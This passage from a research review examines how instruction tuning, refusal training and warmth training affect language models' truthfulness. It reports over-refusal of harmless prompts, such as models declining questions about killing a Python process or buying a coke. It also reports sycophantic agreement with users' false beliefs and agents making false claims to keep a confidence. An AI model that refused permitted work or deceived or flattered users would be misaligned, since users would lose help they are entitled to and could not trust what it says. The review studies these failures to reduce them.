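Model size is a plausible reason for the difference. A base model's own answers contain its mistakes, and in Lin and colleagues' tests about 61% of the 7-billion-parameter model's claims were wrong, compared with 47% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The knowledge-mismatch argument also suggests a limit for models of any size. Training a model on its own answers doesn't teach it new facts, so it should interfere less with what the model already knows. But when the model doesn't know something, its answer is usually a guess, so the training data still contain examples of guessing.

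*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) deals with this by correcting the model's answers before training. A second model compares each answer with a reference to find errors. In a biography, the method deletes the wrong claims. In a mathematical solution, where later steps depend on earlier ones, it replaces everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here."

The researchers could also choose how cautious to make the model. They sampled five answers to each prompt and built the training response from a better or worse one, since a worse answer gives a lower estimate of what the model can do. At the most cautious setting, Llama 3 70B's average correctness on biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding rose from 51% to 87%. But the model gave only 25% of the content needed for a complete answer, about half as much as after ordinary SFT.

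### Removing the claims the model finds least likely

The other approach starts from the human response and removes parts of it. Wu and colleagues developed a method called UNIT-cut, which splits each response into claims and estimates how uncertain the base model is about each one. At every token of a claim, it looks at the other tokens the model considered likely. A separate language model sorts these into ones that would keep the meaning, ones that would contradict it, and ones that would do neither. The score is

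s(token) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

and the claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the scores of all its tokens. Suppose the claim is that Paris has 2 million people, and at the number the model gives a probability of 0.3 to "2," 0.1 to "two" and 0.4 to other numbers. The score for that token is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If every other token scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.5.

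UNIT-cut counts the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. A language model then rewrites each response from the remaining claims, or writes an apology if none remain. Because the cutoff is relative, UNIT-cut removes a quarter of the claims whether the model being tuned knows nearly all of them or very few.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to two sets of human-written responses. One was LIMA, the set of 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues had assembled. The other was LFRQA, which has long answers to questions in seven fields, including medicine and finance. They trained two models for three epochs on different amounts of LFRQA, with and without LIMA. Truthfulness is the share of claims that evidence supports, and informativeness is a win rate against a model trained on LIMA. These are the results with all of LFRQA and no LIMA:

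| Model and test | Truthfulness, original responses | Truthfulness, UNIT-cut | Informativeness, original responses | Informativeness, UNIT-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wider range of subjects | 73.8% | 88.9% | 18.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, biographies | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, wider range of subjects | 80.6% | 83.1% | 39.9% | 45.2% |

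Across all mixtures, cutting claims raised Llama's truthfulness by 2 to 21 points and lowered its informativeness by 6 to 18. Qwen's truthfulness rose by 1 to 14 points, while its informativeness rose in 11 of 16 comparisons and fell in the other five. These consistent gains are strong evidence that the method improves truthfulness on these tests.

The loss of informativeness may be smaller than it looks, because the judge was told to ignore truthfulness and could therefore penalize an answer for leaving out a false claim. The gain in truthfulness is also hard to interpret, because cutting claims makes the training responses shorter as well as more familiar to the model. A model that learns to write shorter answers may make only its safest claims. Comparing the original responses with the cut ones can't separate the effect of length from that of familiarity.

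A second method, UNIT-ref, keeps the whole response and adds a list of the claims the model is uncertain about. As intended, it left the truthfulness and informativeness of the answers almost unchanged. But the lists did a poor job of identifying false claims, so users who checked only the listed claims would miss many errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model listed and the share of true claims that it left off, which would give 50% for random lists. The models scored between 49% and 55%. Even with the real uncertainty scores and the best possible cutoff, the average would have been only 57% to 66%.

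This weakness does not necessarily undermine UNIT-cut. In a human response, where most claims are true, high uncertainty means that the model would probably have written something else. But when the model writes its own answer, a false claim can be the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

A simpler approach is to drop whole examples. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) selected the 5% of Alpaca that ranked highest on familiarity and quality combined. Accuracy on biographies rose from 42.4% to 50.3%. However, three other ways of choosing 5% that weren't designed to avoid unfamiliar facts gave about 48%, so most of the gain came from something other than familiarity. Choosing by familiarity alone made the model worse at following instructions.

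### Asking the base model about each claim

Becker and colleagues developed two methods and compared them with FLAME and UNIT-cut on the same 3,468 OpenAssistant examples. One of them, Evidence Rewrite, is similar to *HALT*. The base model writes an answer and then a longer version of it, a checker compares each claim with Wikipedia, and another model writes a response from the supported claims.

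Recall Rewrite starts from the volunteer's response and tests the base model on it:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the response into claims and sets aside those that need no stored facts, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.
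5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

One volunteer correctly wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, probably because that is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore removed the volunteer's figure and kept the rest of the response.

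The test also gives an estimate of how far human demonstrations go beyond a small model's knowledge. The base model did not reliably recall 21% of the 39,853 claims that needed stored facts. The estimate is rough. In one case, nine of ten answers gave the right year for Warsaw becoming the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, but the method removed the claim because three named the wrong city. About 5% of the removed claims had support from at least six of the ten answers.

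The rewriting turned 302 responses into abstentions, and some were plainly mistakes. In one prompt, the user said they had eaten no food that day and that all pizzas are food, then asked whether they had eaten pizza. The method removed no claims from the response, but GPT-5 mini still replaced it with an abstention.

### What the models gained and lost

The table shows results for Qwen 3 4B on 500 biographies and 500 answers about a wider range of subjects. The numbers of false claims are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

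| Training responses | Biographies: abstentions | True claims | False claims | Wider range: abstentions | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 |

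Recall Rewrite produced the most accurate model. In its biographies, 56.2% of the claims were true, up from 36.0% with the original responses. But the model abstained on about half of the people and made only about half as many true claims. In one model's biographies, UNIT-cut removed almost 2,900 false claims and only 18 true ones.

Which method is better depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with the good a true claim does. On biographies, Recall Rewrite is better than UNIT-cut if the harm is at least 0.6 times the good. On the wider range of subjects, the harm would have to be about 2.7 times the good. If the two are equal on those subjects, Recall Rewrite does worse than the original responses.

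Most of Recall Rewrite's abstentions on biographies were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people on whom it abstained, fewer than 40% of the claims made by the model trained on the original responses were true. That model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. On the wider range of subjects, abstentions were less often sensible. For example, Recall Rewrite abstained on the drug Lovenox, although the other model made 21 claims about it, all of them true.

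Abstaining also accounts for much of the rise in accuracy. For the 248 people both models wrote biographies of, 49% of the original model's claims were true, compared with 36% over the whole test. Recall Rewrite's claims about the same people were 56% true. So about 12 points of the 20-point rise came from skipping people the model knew little about, and about 8 from making better claims about the others.

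The number of abstentions in the training data seems to matter a lot. When Becker and colleagues removed the same claims but included 100 abstentions instead of 302, the model abstained on 66 people, and 43.9% of its claims were true, slightly less than with UNIT-cut. Removing unfamiliar claims therefore helped by itself, but much of Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut came from training the model to abstain.

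As a side effect, this training made the model decline some requests that need no facts. It declined 30 of the 541 IFEval prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and the like. The training data included abstentions on similar requests, such as "Tell me a funny joke!" The model's refusals account for its entire drop on IFEval, from 57.5% to 54.3%. Its average over four general tests fell by less than a point.

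The results were similar for OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims in biographies from 37.3% to 47.3% and the number of abstentions from 3 to 120. OLMo's developers have also released their own versions of the model from each stage of training. The share of true claims in biographies was 30.7% after SFT and 51.8% after two further stages, with 229 abstentions. That final version beat Recall Rewrite on biographies but not on the wider range of subjects (78.5% against 82.7%). The developers used different training data, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

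### Changing only the share of familiar claims

To test the cause more directly, Becker and colleagues made three versions of the training data. All had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. They differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers were known to the base model:

| Known claims in training answers | Abstentions on biographies | True claims in biographies | Abstentions, wider range | True claims, wider range |
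|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that unfamiliar claims in ordinary human demonstrations make a model less truthful. Shorter training responses can't explain the result, because the fully familiar responses were the longest, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 for the unfamiliar ones.

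All three models were trained on the same number of abstentions, but only the first often abstained on biographies. Kang and colleagues found something similar with one-line answers, where training on "I don't know" taught a model when to abstain only if those responses matched the gaps in its knowledge. If the other training answers assert things the model doesn't know, not knowing is no longer a reliable sign that it should abstain.

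Half-familiar data were hardly better than completely unfamiliar data. If that holds elsewhere, removing only some of the unfamiliar claims may help little. But Becker and colleagues tested only three levels of familiarity, on one model and one dataset.

### Why some studies find no harm

Other researchers have reported that instruction tuning does little damage to a model's knowledge. According to Wu and colleagues, *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained models on the 1,000 longest responses in a dataset and found that scores on factual benchmarks did not fall. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early prevented most of the loss. Yet Wu and colleagues trained for only three epochs, and removing unfamiliar claims from the demonstrations still made their models more truthful.

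The length of the answers could explain much of this. A multiple-choice test, or one that asks for a single fact, fixes how many claims the model makes. In a long answer the number can vary, and demonstrations can teach the model to make more claims than its knowledge supports. Lin and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B show how this might happen. Given five sample biographies, the base model made an average of 15.3 correct claims and 13.5 wrong ones. After SFT on human responses, it made 21.1 correct claims and 26.8 wrong ones. The model had not obviously forgotten anything, since it stated more true facts than before, but only about 30% of the additional claims were true, so its overall accuracy fell. The sample biographies may have kept the base model's answers short, in which case the comparison mostly shows how writing more lowers accuracy.

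Early stopping would not necessarily prevent this. A model may learn how much to say within a few hundred examples, long before it memorizes the new facts in them. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on true answers was already answering every question at its best epoch. Self-distillation would not help either, because it only protects facts the model already knows.

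Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models suffer more because more of the training data is unfamiliar to them. Their results support this only in part. Training on all of LFRQA instead of a tenth of it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%, but raised Qwen 2.5 14B's from 41.1% to 49.6%. The Qwen model is larger, but its lower initial accuracy suggests that it didn't know more about the people in the test. The two models also come from different developers, and a fair test of size would compare several models from one family.

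More data does not seem to solve the problem. Becker and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 4B on the far larger Tülu 3 mixture, and only 34.4% of the claims in the biographies the model then wrote were true.

### Rewarding abstention

Researchers who rewrite demonstrations have to estimate, before training, what the model knows. Reinforcement learning can instead score the model's responses during training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

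Their algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a group has one abstention and one wrong answer, their rewards are 0 and −1 and their advantages are +1 and −1, so the model learns to abstain. If the group has one abstention and one correct answer, the rewards are 0 and 1, so the model learns to answer. If the reward were −1 for anything except a correct answer, the model would learn nothing from the first group, because both responses would score the same.

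Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on the true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
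| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

SFT on true answers stopped the model from abstaining and made it less accurate. TruthRL gave far fewer wrong answers and more right ones. It abstained about as often as the model trained on "I don't know" responses, but was better at choosing which questions to answer. It was right on 60% of the questions it attempted, compared with 37% for that model. As in Kang and colleagues' experiment with rewards, the model learned to abstain only when the reward made abstaining worthwhile.

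A higher reward for abstaining makes the model more cautious. In a test with retrieved documents, a reward of −0.5 led to 26.9% wrong answers and 15.4% abstentions, while a reward of +0.5 led to 15.8% and 33.7%. Wei and colleagues also gave extra credit for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but this did not improve the results. They think this is because the model's knowledge changes during training, while the estimate of what it knows stays fixed. If so, demonstrations rewritten in advance would have the same weakness.

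On grade-school mathematics, which was not in the training data, TruthRL solved 84.6% of the problems, while the model trained on "I don't know" responses solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The model trained only on true answers also did poorly, solving 16.3%, down from 83.0% before training, so training to abstain was not the only cause. Both kinds of SFT seem to have damaged the model's ability to work through a problem.

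TruthRL started from models that their developers had already trained as assistants, and its tests require only short answers. Nobody has compared it with Recall Rewrite on the same model. Long answers are harder to reward because one response can contain both true and false claims, and rewarding helpfulness alone can increase errors. When Lin and colleagues followed ordinary SFT with preference training for helpfulness, a judge preferred the new model's responses 72.9% of the time, but the average number of errors per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0. Starting from FLAME's SFT and adding preferences for accurate answers lowered that average to 28.5, with slightly more correct claims.

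## Experiments on refusing harmful requests and on a warmer tone

A model should decline a question when it doesn't know the answer, and sometimes even when it does. People often describe three different conflicts as a single trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when a user wants something dangerous, such as instructions for hurting someone, and with truthfulness when a user would prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, such as confirmation of a false belief. Harmlessness may conflict with truthfulness when a true answer could do harm. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the training data cause much of the conflict in all three cases, although some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable.

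### Why refusals have to be in the data

If every response in the training set complies with its prompt, the model learns to comply, just as it learns to guess if every response gives an answer. The loss has no term for harm, and a request for help with a burglary looks much like any other how-to question. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, and the finished model gave advice on shoplifting.

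*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured this problem in the open models of the time. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Alpaca gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Guanaco, trained on part of the volunteer-written OpenAssistant data, gave only 24 unsafe responses, probably because that data includes some refusals. The Alpaca-trained model could recognize hateful claims, since it generally disagreed with them when asked for its opinion, but it still wrote arguments for them when told to.

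The usual way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests is to train it on harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that this changes only the training set, not the loss. Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that hired workers had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 to generate safe responses, most of them refusals, and reviewed these by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from the Alpaca dataset.

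Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and were much lower with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the data. General ability hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, the model scored 77.1% on BoolQ, a reading test, compared with 77.2% without any. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 33.0%, compared with 30.2%. These tests do not measure whether the model made up more facts in long answers.

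However, the model learned to refuse in a rather shallow way. The researchers had turned the workers' questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. When they trained a model on refusals of the original questions instead, it complied with harmful instructions more often. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples was also overcautious in responding to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous.

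### XSTest and over-refusal

Researchers call this mistake over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that closely resemble them. One harmless prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and its harmful counterpart is about killing a person. Other harmless prompts involve figures of speech, video games or the meanings of dangerous words. The harmful prompts are necessary because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

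Three of the researchers classified the responses by hand. The table counts both full refusals and partial ones, in which a model refuses but also answers:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
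| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Within each model family, the version with a safety prompt refused more harmless requests. But GPT-4 refused nearly as many harmful prompts as Llama 2 and far fewer harmless ones, so a model can protect against harmful requests without refusing as many harmless ones as Llama 2 did.

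Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to lexical overfitting, in which models react to certain words instead of the whole sentence. If "kill" appears in the safety data only in harmful requests, a model can fit that data by refusing every request that contains the word. They could not check this explanation directly because Meta had not published Llama 2's training data. XSTest is a narrow test made up of short English questions. It counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong, so it does not measure truthfulness.

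### Changing how refusals are written

Later experiments support the explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request," and the reasons that follow it. They trained base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety responses:

| Model | Safety responses | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (AdvBench) | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
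|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stock sentence and reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Stock sentence and reasons | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Reasons only | 75% | 4% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Reasons that name the requested act | 83% | 6% | 8% |

Removing the stock sentence greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more harmful answers. Just moving the sentence to the end of the response raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Because the stock sentence is much the same for every harmful request, a model can learn to produce it in response to a single alarming word. The model has to use more of the prompt to give a specific explanation, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal.

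Kim and Kim also tested general ability on six benchmarks. Removing the stock sentence changed average scores by about a point or less. But on one of the benchmarks, the knowledge test MMLU, Llama lost about 6 points and Mistral gained about 4. Since these changes go in opposite directions, they are weak evidence of any general effect on knowledge.

Another remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless prompts that look harmful to the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models more often refuse harmless prompts whose meaning is close to phrases in the safety data, and that adding matching harmless examples substantially reduced this while preserving resistance to attacks. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trained Qwen 3 8B to refuse requests for political persuasion, reports less favorable results. Adding pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts reduced over-refusal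 near the boundary between the two, but the model also failed to refuse slightly more harmful requests. Adding a broader set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful cut over-refusal sharply but raised compliance with harmful requests from near zero.

### From refusals to safe completions

Many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could come from someone who runs firework displays or someone making a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse, gave full instructions for one wording of the question but refused completely when the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

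For GPT-5, OpenAI used a newer method that judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. It changes both SFT and reinforcement learning. To make the SFT data, the team adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt, has a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer, and filters out unsafe answers. The team then trains the new model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt. The demonstrations show three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

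In reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is

r = h · s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but clearly unsafe answer might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would get 0.1, while a safe answer offering useful alternatives, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, would get 0.6. The reward therefore favors answers that are both safe and useful.

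Yuan and colleagues compared two models trained in the same way except for the safety method, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 real prompts on illicit topics:

| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled comparison: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
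| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. On about 9,000 prompts, with a model as the grader, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on clearly malicious requests about the same. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that rise comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, a problem that doesn't affect the reviewers' preferences.

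Unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, neither comparison separates the effect of the new demonstrations from that of the new reward, and the ratings cover safety and helpfulness but not factual accuracy.

These results show that a model can often be both more helpful and safer than one trained to either comply or refuse. Over-refusal is therefore largely a product of the data and the training method. But in answering the pyrotechnic question, GPT-5 withheld technical details that a professional with a legitimate reason would have wanted. No training data can fully resolve this, because the same details would also help someone who intends harm, and the model can't verify who is asking.

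### Training models to sound warmer

Developers also train assistants to be friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether this affects accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 responses from 1,617 ShareGPT conversations in a warmer tone. They told it to keep the exact meaning and facts while adding empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They then checked a random sample of 50 rewrites against the originals.

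They then fine-tuned five assistants on the rewritten conversations for two epochs: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Each original and warm model answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), *TruthfulQA* (popular misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and responded to 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote disinformation. GPT-4o graded the responses. They excluded refusals and abstentions from the analysis, except on the disinformation test, where refusing was correct.

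The warm models made more errors on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on *TruthfulQA*, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points, from original rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.

The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. One such prompt asks for the capital of France and adds that the user thinks it is London. The gap between warm and original models varied with what the user added:

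| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from several regressions, so small differences between them mean little. But the warm models were clearly more likely to agree with users' mistakes, a behavior called sycophancy. When a user who felt down said the Earth was flat, an original model corrected the claim, while a warm model expressed sympathy and agreed.

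### Whether warmth is the cause

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models scored close to the originals on MMLU and grade-school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter responses (734 characters compared with 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

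As the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a colder tone (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained the three larger models, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, on them. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not by itself cause the loss of accuracy in these models. The comparison is less reliable for GPT-4o, because its cold version was trained at a lower learning rate and may have changed less.

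The team also tested the original models with a system prompt that told them to be warm. This usually lowered accuracy too, though less consistently than fine-tuning did. When users stated false beliefs, Qwen's accuracy fell by as much as 14 points and Llama 70B's by as much as 12. Forgotten facts can't explain these losses, since a system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters.

One control was missing: training on the original, unrewritten conversations. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added it for three models with about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, nearly ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues. They also wrote warm responses to 4,803 prompts that more closely matched the tests. These are the average accuracies of the three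 models:

| Training data | *TruthfulQA* | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 76% | 56% | 64% |
| ShareGPT, original responses | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| ShareGPT, warm responses | 71% | 50% | 59% |
| Task-matched prompts, warm responses | 76% | 55% | 64% |

Training on the original responses reduced performance on these tests as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long training conversations and short test questions. Training on the task-matched prompts barely reduced performance, but those prompts came from the training portions of datasets chosen to match the tests, so the models had also been trained on similar tasks.

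The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Llama 8B was the only model that also lost general knowledge, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it, so ordinary damage from fine-tuning may explain much of its decline. The cold models they did train make that explanation unlikely for the larger models. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of *TruthfulQA* and MedQA, which give a model little chance to soften a correction.

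Their sycophancy test also provides little evidence about agreement with false beliefs. Before any extra training, the three models resisted the user's view in only about 4% to 6% of cases, which left little room for warmth to make them worse. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a warm system prompt, its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, which supports Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmth can reduce accuracy even without fine-tuning.

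A uniformly warm tone seems to be a poor choice. Shi and colleagues wrote versions of both datasets whose tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where the user might want agreement, and warm for emotional support. In all six comparisons, models trained on these versions were more honest than the uniformly warm models on MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The test used only 125 examples, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

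A response can sympathize with a user and still correct a mistake, so warmth and truthfulness don't necessarily conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the conflict may come from human conversation, where people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. Helpfulness and truthfulness are harder to reconcile when the model doesn't know the answer, because the user wants information it can't supply. Better demonstrations can teach it to abstain, but only more knowledge or access to a source would let it answer.

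### Refusals and the truth

Harmlessness and truthfulness have no such built-in conflict, because declining to answer doesn't assert anything false. *Position* also distinguishes leaving something out from stating a falsehood, and argues that a model can usually decline a topic without being dishonest.

A model can state falsehoods when it explains a refusal. When Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request." With its original system prompt, it also dismissed a question about blowing up a balloon as "not meaningful." A model that learns a stock explanation along with a refusal may repeat the explanation where it isn't true.

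Models also make false statements when they could decline to explain. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to keep the reason for a request confidential. Of 100 agents, 30 made a false claim and 34 misled in other ways. An added instruction to be honest hardly changed this: 28 made false claims and 38 misled in other ways. The experiment is about confidentiality, not harm, but it shows that a model allowed to stay silent may not do so.

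The strongest evidence of a conflict between truthfulness and refusing harmful requests comes from changing a model's internal activity while it answers. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small addition to Llama 3 8B on wrong answers to *TruthfulQA* questions, then applied its effect in reverse to push the model toward true answers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on *TruthfulQA* rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the share of harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. At a weaker setting, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, and 2.2% of the harmful requests succeeded. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also weakened refusals.

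This shows that one way of increasing truthfulness can damage refusals, but it doesn't show that every way must. Mahmoud and colleagues report that fine-tuning can preserve refusals without increasing hallucination if it protects the internal features associated with refusing. Their example also shows that a model can answer a question without being truthful. A model that no longer refuses a loaded question about race and crime lists six crime rates, all ending in 44.6 or 44.9, which it probably made up.

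Later fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, for reasons unrelated to truthfulness. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, even though they made more factual errors. But *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary warmth training made models comply with more harmful requests. If further training leaves either accuracy or refusals intact, developers therefore can't assume it has left the other intact.

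## What changes inside the model

Instruction tuning could make a model less truthful by removing facts or by changing how the model uses the facts it still has. Researchers have looked for both effects by comparing base models with their tuned versions, and most of their findings suggest the second. Tuned models appear to store facts in the same places as before and keep an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. Some base models also have a signal for whether a name is familiar, and later training can connect it to declining to answer. Many of the tuned models in these studies had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the results do not always show the effect of demonstrations alone.

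### How often the next token changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had the tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

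Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model were unshifted, meaning the base model also ranked them first, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Shifted tokens, those outside the top three, made up roughly 5% to 8% of the total in each of three pairs of base and tuned models. In two of those pairs, the tuned model had gone through SFT only. Most shifted tokens were stylistic or related to safety, such as "Thank," "However" and "cannot," and the base and tuned models differed most near the start of a response. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name and weight were unshifted. Lin and colleagues see these results as direct support for the claim that tuning teaches mainly style.

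The measurement makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues text written by the tuned model. Once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", the base model only has to continue an answer that has already started. A few shifted tokens can also change the rest of a response. At a rate of 6%, a 200-token response has 12 shifted tokens, and a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal.

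A single word can make an answer false. In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. Base Mistral 7B, with a suitable prompt, correctly gave the new name, but the SFT version answered "No." The opening words of a response often determine whether the model answers or abstains, so truthfulness can change a lot even when only a small share of tokens shifts. The ranks also don't capture changes in confidence. A token that was already the most likely one counts as unshifted even if its probability rises from 30% to 95%.

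*Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning, like SFT, changes few tokens, mostly replacing them with ones the base model already ranked highly.

### How far a prompt can replace tuning

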